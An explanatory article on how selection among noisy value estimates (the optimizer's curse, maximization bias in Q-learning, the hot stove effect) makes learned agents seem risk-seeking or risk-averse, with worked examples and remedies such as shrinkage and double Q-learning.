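# How optimistic value estimates turn into risk-seeking behavior in learned agents

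## Why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate was unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and studied it in decision analysis, the discipline that ranks investments or projects by their expected value. The effect also applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards what to do, because these agents often choose the action with the highest estimated value at every step.

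The effect matters for safety because an agent that overestimates a gamble may choose it over a safer option that is actually as good or better. Often, though, the option the agent overestimates is still the right choice.

### How a learned agent represents value

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop between an agent and an environment. For a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse, the state is its situation, such as its position and battery charge. An action is something it can do in that state, such as turning left. After each action the environment returns a numerical reward, such as 10 for a delivered parcel, minus 1 for every minute on the way, and minus 100 for driving off the loading dock. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, so a delivery that takes four minutes has a return of 6. Many systems also discount later rewards. With a discount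 factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "turn left at the charging station".

The robot cannot know in advance what return an action will bring. Its value estimate is a guess at the average return, such as "turning left here brings 6". The critic is the learned part of the agent that produces these estimates. In some designs, a separate part called the actor picks the actions and learns from the critic's estimates. In others, the agent follows a greedy policy, which means it takes whichever action has the highest value estimate. Near the edge of the dock, the robot is in a hazardous state, meaning that some available actions lead to a large or irreversible loss, so a wrong estimate there can do serious harm.

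Estimates can be wrong because there is too little data, and outcomes can vary even when the estimates are right. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses the example of a biased coin, which involves both problems. Someone who has flipped the coin three times knows little about its chance of landing heads. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more flips reduce it. The next flip is still random no matter how many came before, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction depends on how one models the situation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a person who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the toss better than chance, and part of the randomness would then count as ignorance.

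The optimizer's curse depends on errors in the estimates, so the uncertainty behind it is epistemic. Randomness in the outcomes contributes indirectly, by making averages over small samples unreliable. If an action's return has a standard deviation of 10, an average over 100 independent trials has a standard error of 1, and an average over 25 trials has a standard error of 2.

### The optimizer's curse

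Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options, each with a true value of 0. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option is worth 0, so the analyst is disappointed by 0.85 on average.

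Unbiased estimates can produce a biased result because the analyst acts on an option's estimate only when it is the highest, which happens mostly when its error is positive. "Unbiased" describes the average over all the estimates the analyst might make for that option, including those not acted on. In the example, each option has the highest estimate a third of the time, and its estimate then averages 0.85. Since its average over all cases is 0, its estimate must average about minus 0.43 in the other two thirds, when the analyst doesn't act on it.

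The general proof takes two comparisons. Call the chosen option k and the truly best option m.

- The estimate of k is at least as high as the estimate of m, or the analyst would have chosen m.
- The true value of k is at most the true value of m, since m is the best.

Therefore, (estimate of k − true value of k) is at least (estimate of m − true value of m). The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate of m is unbiased, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if noise never affects which option has the highest estimate. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent, though the size of the effect depends on both.

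The expected disappointment grows in proportion to the noise in the value estimates. For three equally good options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10, it is 8.5. It also grows with the number of options, though each extra option adds less. For equally good options, it is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. An agent that considers more candidates therefore tends to find a higher top estimate, even if the candidates are no better.

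Errors that the options share cause less bias. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks it. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are high half the time and low half the time, and the bias disappears. For example, an oil company that misjudges how much oil a field holds misjudges all its plans for that field together, so the error doesn't favor any one plan.

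True differences between the options shrink the effect too, because noise then has less say in which one wins. Smith and Winkler spread the true values of three options evenly, at minus Δ, 0 and plus Δ, and kept the noise at 1. The disappointment figures they first printed for this case came from a faulty simulation and were too low. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them:

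| Distance between neighboring true values (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a distance of 1, the original figure was 0.22, less than half the correct one, and the old numbers still appear in teaching material. According to the corrected figures, options have to differ by about twice the noise before the curse becomes small.

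An option can disappoint even when choosing it was not a mistake. Disappointment is largest in the top row of the table, where the analyst loses nothing by the choice because all three options are worth the same. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how companies should read experiments that test several treatments at once, gives the exact relation. The gap between the winner's estimate and its own true value equals the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option, plus the regret, which is the value lost by not picking the best option. At a distance of 1, the analyst picks wrongly 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so regret accounts for at least 0.27 of the 0.54 disappointment. At a distance of 0, regret accounts for none of the 0.85.

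*The optimizer's curse*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses the same distinction for decision trees, where choices alternate with chance events. Someone who picks the better-looking branch at each choice may be making the best decision the information allows. But if they then average the winning estimates to value the whole tree, the result will be too high. Q-learning, which trains a critic on the maximum of its own estimates, has a similar structure, and the effect there is called maximization bias.

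The winner's curse in auctions is closely related. When several bidders estimate the value of the same thing, the one who overestimates it most tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives several examples. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. This gap is suggestive at most, because bids also reflect strategy and nobody knew the leases' true value. Classroom auctions provide cleaner evidence: when students bid on a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders still earned part of the predicted profit, while groups of six or seven lost money, which fits the idea that the curse grows with the number of estimates.

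### Shrinking the estimate before choosing

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what one believed beforehand. They describe this as "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the true values of options of this kind scatter normally around a prior mean, and each estimate equals the true value plus independent normal noise. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior mean, the best guess after seeing the estimate:

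posterior mean = a × estimate + (1 − a) × prior mean

a = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. With a prior mean of 10, a prior standard deviation of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 1, a is 4/5, and an estimate of 15 becomes 14. If the noise standard deviation is 4, a falls to 1/5 and the same estimate becomes 11. Statisticians call this pull toward the prior mean shrinkage. In the example of three worthless options, the true values do not vary, so a is 0 and every estimate shrinks to the true value of 0, which leaves no room for disappointment.

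In a less extreme case, ten options have true values that scatter around 0 with standard deviation 1, and the noise also has standard deviation 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 1.41, the square root of 2, and the highest of the ten is 2.18 on average (1.54 × 1.41). The weight a is 1/2, so the formula lowers that figure to 1.09, which matches the chosen option's average true value. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean causes no disappointment on average, because the posterior mean already accounts for all the information used to make the choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves this, and also proves that choosing by posterior means yields at least as much true value on average as choosing by the raw estimates.

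In that example, though, shrinkage corrects the estimates without changing which option is chosen, because it preserves the options' order when they all have the same prior and the same noise. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others.

Both proofs assume that the prior matches the actual distribution of true values and that the noise variance is right. If the analyst with ten options believes the noise standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, the weight is 0.8, the winner's estimate shrinks only from 2.18 to 1.74, and a disappointment of 0.65 remains. A very wide prior pushes the weight toward 1 and leaves the raw estimates almost unchanged. Shrinkage also raises estimates that lie below the prior mean, so a prior built on ordinary actions can make the estimate too favorable for an action that is far worse than usual and has little data.

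Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires probability distributions, and asks where they would come from in practice. One answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. *SAGE* (2026) does this for an agent that improves prompts through repeated experiments. In each cycle, the agent promoted the candidate with the largest observed gain and used that gain as its estimate of the effect. The chained gains came to 29.4%. The correction fits one prior to all the candidates and moves each result toward their common mean. The noise had a larger standard deviation than the true effects, so the formula keeps less than half of a typical candidate's distance from that mean. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to avoid treating them all alike under one common prior. Both approaches work best with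 a large set of comparable options, which an agent in an unfamiliar state may not have.

Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value, then picks the option whose estimate could be off by the largest multiple of its error scale before its value falls below that minimum. The decision maker still needs a sense of how large the errors are and has to choose the minimum.

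One can also choose an option with one set of data and estimate its value from an independent set. The second estimate had no part in the selection, so it stays unbiased, but less data goes into the choice. Berman and colleagues found in simulations that no single correction was best for every purpose. Splitting the data worked best against bias when the treatments were nearly equal, while the uncorrected averages did best when the treatments differed a lot. They also recommended using the uncorrected averages to pick the winner, because regret depends only on which option one picks.

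### Three meanings of "risk-seeking"

An agent may keep choosing gambles because it values them more than their average return. Economists model this preference with a utility function, which converts returns into the quantity the agent maximizes. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses U(x) = e^(βx)/β, where x is the return and a positive β makes the agent risk-seeking. With β = 1, a sure return of 1 has a utility of 2.72, while a fair coin flip between 0 and 2 has an average utility of 4.19. The agent therefore takes the coin flip even though both options return 1 on average, and it may do so with perfectly accurate estimates.

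Designers also build in optimism so that an agent will explore. A common method, which Murphy describes, adds a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has seldom tried. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) derives a bonus from a utility function that converts uncertainty into value. If the agent's belief about a quantity is normal with mean μ and variance σ², its optimistic value is μ + σ²/(2τ), where τ sets the strength of the effect. With μ = 5, σ = 2 and τ = 1, the agent values the uncertain option at 7 and prefers it to a well-known option worth 6. As data accumulate, σ shrinks and so does the bonus. The resulting agent outperformed other exploration methods on DeepSea, a test environment in which rewards are hard to find. But because the bonus depends on how little the agent knows, a dangerous ledge can earn as large a bonus as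 a safe corridor if the agent has explored neither.

The optimizer's curse concerns a different case, in which the agent has no preference for risk and no exploration bonus, but its estimates are wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot estimates a return of 7 for a shortcut along the dock, where the true average, including falls, is 2. It correctly estimates 6 for the longer route. The robot takes the shortcut because 7 is more than 6, but its choice looks risk-seeking to an observer who knows the true averages.

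We cannot tell which kind of agent we are watching from its choices alone. In *Risk evaluation and behaviour*, Field and Bonsall (2018) discuss experiments that offer an animal a sure reward and a variable one with the same average. The experimenter knows that the averages are equal, but the animal has to infer them from a limited number of trials, and may prefer one option because it has estimated it as better. Field and Bonsall also conclude that the animal's two estimates can never agree in finite time, but their own formulas contradict this. With a uniform prior and four trials of each option, a sure 2 and a gamble between 3 and 1 both have an estimated value of 5/3 if the gamble has paid 3 once. Still, the possibility that the estimates differ is enough to undermine the usual interpretation of such experiments.

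Simulations confirm that mistaken estimates can be enough to cause risk-seeking. In *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014), agents that overestimated the probability of good outcomes took risks and kept gambling. These agents were optimistic by design, so the result doesn't show whether noise and selection alone would produce such optimism.

The cases respond differently to more accurate estimates. The robot loses its reason to drive along the dock, and an exploration bonus gets used up, but a real preference for gambles remains. Inflated estimates produce the mistaken kind of risk-seeking only when the errors favor the gamble over the safe option by more than the true difference between them. If the robot overrates both routes by 5, it still takes the better one.

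## When inflated estimates change the choice

The warehouse robot that overrated both its routes by 5 still took the better one. The same holds for any number of options, because adding the same constant to every estimate leaves their order unchanged. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) therefore write that they would not expect uniformly inflated values to make a learned policy worse.

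Overestimating values by a constant leaves the agent's choice unchanged only if the constant applies to every option it compares. For example, a robot might set out on a delivery only if it estimates a return above 0, the value of staying parked. If it overrates every delivery by 5 and the best one is truly worth −3, it estimates a return of 2 and sets out. It still picks the best delivery, but it should have stayed parked. The same error can arise whenever an agent decides whether to act and knows the value of not acting, or when it chooses between gambles and a safe option whose known value serves as the threshold.

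Random errors can also change how the options rank, even if no option's estimate is too high on average. Whether these errors make an agent favor gambles depends on how noisy the estimates are, how many gambles there are and how the agent collected its data.

### Noisy gambles against a known safe option

Value estimates for gambles tend to be noisier, because an average over variable outcomes takes more trials to settle. This noise gives the gamble no advantage in a choice between two equally good options. If the agent knows one value exactly and the error in the other is symmetric, the noisy option has the higher estimate half the time. But if ten options are all worth 0 and the agent knows nine of the values exactly, the noisy option has the highest estimate half the time, so the agent picks it five times as often as it would by choosing at random. The other half of the time, the noisy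 option has the lowest estimate and the agent picks one of the other nine.

Noise can also lead an agent to choose an option that is truly worse. Suppose the agent knows that a safe option is worth 1 but has to estimate the value of a risky option, which is truly worth 0. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, it exceeds 1 in 2% of cases, and if the standard deviation is 2, this rises to 31%.

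The agent makes this mistake much more often when it has more risky options. Suppose it has K of them, each truly worth 0 and estimated with an independent error of standard deviation 2. The agent avoids a mistake only if all K estimates stay below 1. Each does so with probability 0.69, so the agent takes a risky option with probability 1 − 0.69^K.

| Number of risky options (K) | Average of the highest risky estimate | Agent takes a risky option | The same, after shrinkage |
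|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 84% | 3% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 97.5% | 6% |

The agent loses 1 on average each time it makes such a choice. With ten risky options it almost always makes the wrong choice, although it has no preference for risk and each of its estimates is unbiased. Knowing the safe option's value exactly makes the wrong choice more likely here. If the agent's estimate of the safe option were as noisy as the others, that option would sometimes look better than it is, and the agent would take a risky one only about 81% of the time at K = 10.

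The last column uses a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the risky options. The shrinkage formula then keeps only a fifth of each estimate, so a risky option needs an estimate above 5 before the agent prefers it to the safe one. Shrinkage changes the choice here because it lowers the high risky estimates but not the safe option's known value of 1.

The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the agent keeps half of each estimate and still takes one of ten risky options 82% of the time. A tight prior can also make the agent reject a good option. If a single risky option were truly worth 2, the agent would choose it 69% of the time using its raw estimate, but only 7% of the time after shrinkage with the tighter prior.

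### Rare disasters in small samples

Even an agent that compares only a few options can overrate a gamble whose losses are rare. Suppose the robot's shortcut along the dock returns 7 on a normal trip, but on 5% of trips the robot falls, which lowers the return by 100. As before, the true average is 2 and the longer route is worth 6. If the robot averages the returns of ten trips, there is a 60% chance that none of them included a fall. Its estimate is then 7, and it prefers the shortcut. A single fall would have brought the estimate down to −3. The estimate is unbiased, since it averages 2 across many such robots, but most of them overrate the shortcut. With fifty trips each, only the 8% of robots that never fell would prefer the shortcut, since a single fall would bring the estimate down to 5.

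People make the same error. *The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 50 students read the odds of several gambles and 50 others learned them by clicking on boxes that produced sample outcomes. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled.

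The samplers typically drew about seven outcomes per option, and a 10% event fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time. Across all six problems, 44% of the sampling sequences did not include the rare outcome. When that outcome was bad, students who had never seen it always took the gamble. About 66% of those who had seen it also took the gamble, so never having seen the loss explains only part of the result.

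### The hot stove effect

The agents discussed so far collected their data before choosing. An agent that learns while it acts can correct some of its mistakes, but it corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. It repeats an action it overrates, so new results can correct the estimate, but it avoids an action it underrates and gets no more data about it.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on any stove, hot or cold. They showed that the tendency to repeat what has worked biases a learner against both risky and novel alternatives. The learner may therefore look risk-averse without disliking risk. Slower learning or a less reliable memory weakens the bias, but it also makes the learner stick longer with alternatives that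 really are poor.

The learner need not avoid the action completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example where payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it isn't. It then averages all its samples.

Suppose the first two samples average 1. Ten more samples with an expected value of 0 pull the overall average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, the single extra sample pulls the overall average up only to −2/3. Bad luck therefore keeps more weight than good luck. The final average is −0.141 in expectation, and it is negative 59% of the time. For k first samples, then h more after a positive average or l more after a negative one, the general formula is

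bias = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bias grows in proportion to σ, and at σ = 5 it is −0.705. A learner of this kind will thus underrate a variable action more than a steady one with the same average.

Bayesian estimates remove only part of the problem. Denrell proves that the beliefs of Bayesian learners with a correct prior equal the prior mean on average, however the learners decide to sample. Most learners still end up with a belief below that mean. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a payoff variance of 5, the same sampling rule left 57.7% of simulated learners with a negative belief. The negative beliefs come from few samples and so stay close to the prior, while the less common positive beliefs come from more data and can be more extreme.

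### Why epsilon-greedy learners avoid variable actions

The same bias appears in one of the simplest learning algorithms. A bandit problem is a task in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the payoff of the action it picked. An epsilon-greedy learner picks the action with the highest average payoff so far, except that with a small probability ε it picks at random from all of them. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, proved that this learner comes to choose a constant payoff with probability approaching 1, even over variable actions with the same average. Their theorem has these conditions:

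- The exploration rate ε falls to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. A rate of 1/t in round t satisfies both requirements.
- One action always pays the same amount, and no other action pays more on average.
- The payoffs of every other action have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean.

If the safe action always pays 0, the learner's choice depends on the running total of the risky action's payoffs. While this total is positive, the learner takes the risky action in almost every round, so the total keeps changing and can soon fall below zero. The probability that such a random walk stays positive for n steps is roughly 1/√(πn), or 6% for 100 steps. Once the total is negative, the learner takes the risky action only when it explores. With an exploration rate ε of 0.01 and two actions, that is about once in 200 rounds. Ten steps of the walk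 therefore take about ten rounds when the total is positive and about 2,000 when it is negative, so at any given time the learner is probably stuck with a negative estimate.

In simulations with ε = 1/t, the learner quickly settled on a constant payoff of 0 over payoffs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 or between −1 and 1. It also preferred a constant 0.5 to payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 2, which have the same average. When none of the good actions was constant, it chose the less variable ones more often but not exclusively. Haupt and Narayanan also report the effect for a constant 10 against an exponential distribution, which is asymmetric. They give the distribution's rate as 10, which would make its mean 0.1, so the test is informative only if they meant 10 to be the mean.

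Preferring the safe action lowers the learner's average payoff only when the risky action is better. The learner eventually finds the better action, but this can take a long time. In one simulation from an earlier version of the paper, *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022), the safe action always returned 0, while the risky one returned payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, which average 0.1. After 1,000 rounds the learner still chose the safe action more than half the time. At a rate of 1/t, it explores only about 7.5 times in 1,000 rounds, and one in three of those trials went to another action that always returned −1, so the risky action had very few chances to recover from a bad start.

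### Reweighting and optimism as corrections

Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections, and both make the learner "risk-neutral" in the sense that it eventually chooses equally good actions equally often.

In the first, the learner divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which it chose the action. If that probability was 0.01, the payoff counts ten times as much. The running total moves in only one round out of 100, but its steps are ten times as large, so its variance per round is the same as when the learner takes the action every time. The total no longer gets stuck below zero. The proof covers two actions with mean 0, one of them constant, and requires plenty of exploration. The simulations used an exploration rate of t^−0.49. When Haupt and Narayanan lowered the rate to 1/t, or added a third action that always paid −1, the learner favored the safe action again.

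Dividing by the probability itself is the standard way to build an unbiased estimate from data collected with unequal probabilities, but in simulation it made the learner risk-loving. When a neglected action has a probability of 0.01, its payoffs count 100 times as much, so the total moves faster below zero than above it and spends most of its time above zero.

The other correction is an optimism bonus. After t rounds, the learner adds ρ√(log t / N) to the average of an action it has taken N times. With ρ = 2, after 1,000 rounds, an action with ten trials gets a bonus of 1.66 and one with 500 trials gets 0.24, so the learner goes back to the neglected action. This works for any number of equally good actions if ρ is large enough. In simulations, ρ = 2 was enough, while ρ = 0.02 left the learner risk-averse. But the learner has to keep retrying actions that went badly, including those that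 went badly because they are dangerous.

### Which data favor which effect

The hot stove effect and the optimizer's curse can both occur in the same data. In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) separate the ways data can influence an estimate. If the learner samples an action more after good results, its average tends to be too low at any fixed time. In their simulations of three actions over 200 rounds, standard learning methods underestimated all three. But choosing the action with the highest average afterward adds an upward bias to its estimate.

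Stopping early on good news also raises estimates. Someone who flips a fair coin until the first head, and then divides heads by flips, will estimate the chance of heads at 0.69 on average. When an algorithm uses its results to decide what to sample, when to stop and which action to select, the net bias can be upward or downward. Shin and colleagues proved that for lil'UCB, one such algorithm for finding the best action, the average observed reward of the action it reports is always too high in expectation.

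Inflated estimates are therefore most likely to favor gambles when data collection ends before the choice. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records, or makes one irreversible decision, gets no further trials that could expose an overestimate. Testing an action more after bad results also biases estimates upward. In Denrell's example, a learner that takes ten extra samples after a negative average and one after a positive average ends up with a bias of +0.141. Engineers who rerun only the tests their system failed would overrate it for the same reason.

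An agent is more likely to be cautious when it chooses repeatedly, explores little and sees only the payoffs of the options it chose. Language models may often be in this position, since *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes them as prone to over-exploit known rewards in bandit tasks. That alone does not show that they avoid variable actions. If the agent also sees the payoffs of the options it did not choose, it can correct its underestimates without taking any risk. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) predicts that this information increases risk taking.

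When losses are rare, small samples favor the gamble, while the hot stove effect favors the safe option. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students choose 400 times between a sure 3 points and a gamble that paid 4 points with 80% probability and otherwise nothing. They saw only the payoffs of their own choices. They took the gamble 48% of the time, compared with 63% in earlier experiments with the same options. Fujikawa concludes that the two effects roughly canceled out. But the students varied widely. Some never took the gamble, three took it exactly once, and one took it every time. When the gamble instead paid 32 points with 10% probability, both effects favored the safe option, and the students took the gamble 22% of the time.

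*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* also finds that a learner can become risk-seeking when large losses are rare. The shortcut along the dock is an example. A robot that learns as it drives, and always takes the route with the higher average return, gets a return of 7 on a normal first trip and keeps using the shortcut. On average, its first fall comes on the twentieth trip. That fall almost always brings the shortcut's average below 6, and the robot then switches to the longer route, unless the fall has destroyed it.

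## How Q-learning turns noise into optimism, and what double estimators repair

A robot that averages complete returns, like the one that gives up the dock shortcut after its first fall, learns only from rewards it has received. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, lets the agent learn in the middle of a trip. After every step, it trains the critic on the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate of what will follow. But that estimate is the highest of several noisy numbers, so it tends to be too high, and training passes the error back to earlier states.

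### Where the maximum enters

In the simplest case, the critic is a table with one value estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then makes an update in three steps:

1. It looks up its estimates for all the actions available in s′ and takes the highest.
2. It multiplies that number by the discount factor γ and adds r. The result is the bootstrap target.
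3. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way toward the target. The learning rate α sets how far.

As formulas:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions a′

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (target − old Q(s, a))

For example, the warehouse robot drives for a minute, for a reward of −1, and reaches a junction with three exits. Each exit is truly worth 6, but the robot estimates them at 4, 5 and 9, so its errors average zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is −1 + 0.99 × 9 = 7.91, when it should be −1 + 0.99 × 6 = 4.94. If the robot's old estimate for driving to the junction was 4 and α is 0.1, the new one is 4.39, and further updates move it toward 7.91. The robot loses nothing at the junction, because all the exits are equally good, but it now overestimates the aisle leading there and may prefer it to another aisle.

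Underestimates spread less easily than overestimates, because the maximum ignores a low estimate if another action has a higher one. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives separate upper bounds on the two kinds of error, and the bound on overestimates can shrink more slowly. Upper bounds alone don't show that overestimates last longer in every run, but Lee also constructed examples in which they do.

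### How the error grows from step to step

The first analysis of this problem came from Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied critics that generalize from the states they have seen, as neural networks do, and therefore always have some error. In their model, each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −e and e. If all m actions in the next state are equally good, the target is too high on average by

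γ × e × (m − 1)/(m + 1)

On average, m random errors scattered between −e and e divide the interval into m + 1 equal gaps of length 2e/(m + 1). The highest error therefore lies, on average, one gap below e, at e − 2e/(m + 1) = e(m − 1)/(m + 1). The update multiplies this error by the discount factor γ. With e = 1, m = 10 actions and γ = 0.99, each target is too high by 0.81 on average.

This is the worst case for errors of this kind. If the best action's value exceeds every other's by more than 2e, noise can't change which estimate is highest, and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation tasks to come close to the worst case, because many movements lead to almost equally good places. They expected less bias in board games, where few moves are good.

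The bias also accumulates. Each state's estimate includes the next state's bias, multiplied by γ, and adds its own 0.81. After ten steps the total is 7.7, and after 100 it is 51. If every state adds the same bias, the total approaches 0.81/(1 − 0.99) = 81. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would approach only 7.4.

Inflation accumulates over the remaining steps, so it can make a longer path look better than a shorter one. In one of Thrun and Schwartz's examples, the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. With five actions and e = 0.1, each maximum is too high by 0.067. With a discount factor of 0.95, the action that enters the goal is worth 1, but the critic's estimate for the step before it is 0.95 × 1.067 = 1.01. Being farther from the goal looks better than being next to it, so the agent has no reason to approach. Preventing this would require a discount factor below 0.94.

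Thrun and Schwartz also simulated a robot that had to drive around an obstacle to a goal. Their most successful learner failed completely with discount factors of 0.98 and above. One of the weaker learners often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

Lowering the discount factor is one possible way to correct overestimation. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, tested this with a neural network that learned to balance a pole on a cart. With a discount factor of 0.999, the correct value of the starting state was about 181, and the network's estimate was too high by 1,459. With a factor of 0.97, the error fell to 3.5 and the network balanced the pole just as well. But a lower factor also makes the agent give less weight to the future. A loss 100 steps away counts for 90% of its size at 0.999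 but only 5% at 0.97, so the agent may ignore delayed harm.

The highest estimate is more likely to be one that is too high when there are more actions to compare. A critic that evaluates a whole team of agents has to compare combinations of actions, and five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations. *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound on the bias, and this bound grows with the square root of the number of agents.

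### The roulette test

Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), showed that Q-learning can learn to prefer gambling even when every bet loses money on average. In his simulated roulette game, the agent could place one of 170 different $1 bets or walk away. Almost every bet lost 5.3 cents on average and led back to the same state. Walking away ended the game and was worth 0. In each trial, the algorithm updated its estimates for all 171 actions, using a discount factor of 0.95.

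After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the number of updates so far, Q-learning estimated the value of every bet to be between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that fell more slowly, 1/n^0.8, reduced the estimates to about $9.60. With either set of estimates, a greedy agent would keep betting forever. The hot stove effect could not lower the estimates because the algorithm updated every action equally often.

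Q-learning overestimated the value of all the bets by almost the same amount, so the error mainly affected the choice between acting and stopping, as with the parked robot. The target for a bet includes the maximum estimated value of future bets, but walking away ends the task, so its target stays at 0. In general, maximization bias can favor actions that continue a task over actions that end it.

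More trials correct the error slowly. Once the noise has settled, an update at a learning rate of 1/n removes 5%/n of the inflation that the bets share, so ten times as many trials shrink it by only about 11%. Unlike an exploration bonus, which fades with repeated trials, the inflation was still large for bets that Q-learning had tried 100,000 times.

### One table selects, the other evaluates

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables, A and B, and trains them on separate experiences. For each update, the algorithm picks one of the tables at random. If it picks A, then A selects the best-looking action in the next state, but B supplies the value:

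target for A = r + γ × Q_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a′)

When the algorithm updates B, the tables swap roles. At the robot's junction, suppose table A has the old estimates of 4, 5 and 9, and table B has 7, 6 and 5. The third exit has the highest estimate in table A, and its estimate in table B is 5, so the target is 3.95 instead of 7.91. This target is too low, but, as with any split of the data, B's error is unrelated to the choice of exit, so over many such cases the target averages the correct 4.94.

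When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning's target is too low on average, because A sometimes selects a worse action and B's estimate of that action is unbiased. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and both tables have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Table A selects the worse action 24% of the time, so B's estimate averages 0.76. This is too low by 0.24, which is the regret from A's selection. The maximum of a single table, which Q-learning uses, would average 1.20, too high by 0.20. If the single table's data is split between the two tables, their estimates are noisier, and B's estimate averages only 0.69.

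In the roulette game, double Q-learning quickly learned values close to the true ones. Results were more mixed in a second test, a three-by-three grid where every step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. The correct value of the starting state was 0.36, but when Wagenbach and Sabatelli repeated the test, Q-learning estimated it at about 14.75 and double Q-learning at about −7.58. In van Hasselt's experiment, double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, although its estimates weren't much more accurate.

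Underestimation can also make an agent too cautious. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's blackjack experiments, double Q-learning tended to stop drawing cards too early. Versions of Q-learning with a constant learning rate or averaged rewards overestimated slightly but earned more.

Van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning eventually finds the optimal values if it stores them in tables and keeps trying every action. This guarantee does not extend to critics that approximate the values. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the underestimation creates several stable sets of estimates, and an agent can get stuck in one that is not optimal.

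Both biases can grow with the number of actions. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested between 20 and 80 actions, all with an average reward of 0. With more actions, Q-learning's highest estimate rose further above zero and double Q-learning's fell further below it. The second result is puzzling, since van Hasselt's proof implies that a double estimate from independent, unbiased tables has no bias when all actions are equally good. The hot stove effect may explain it, because Li and colleagues say both algorithms collected their data with epsilon-greedy choices.

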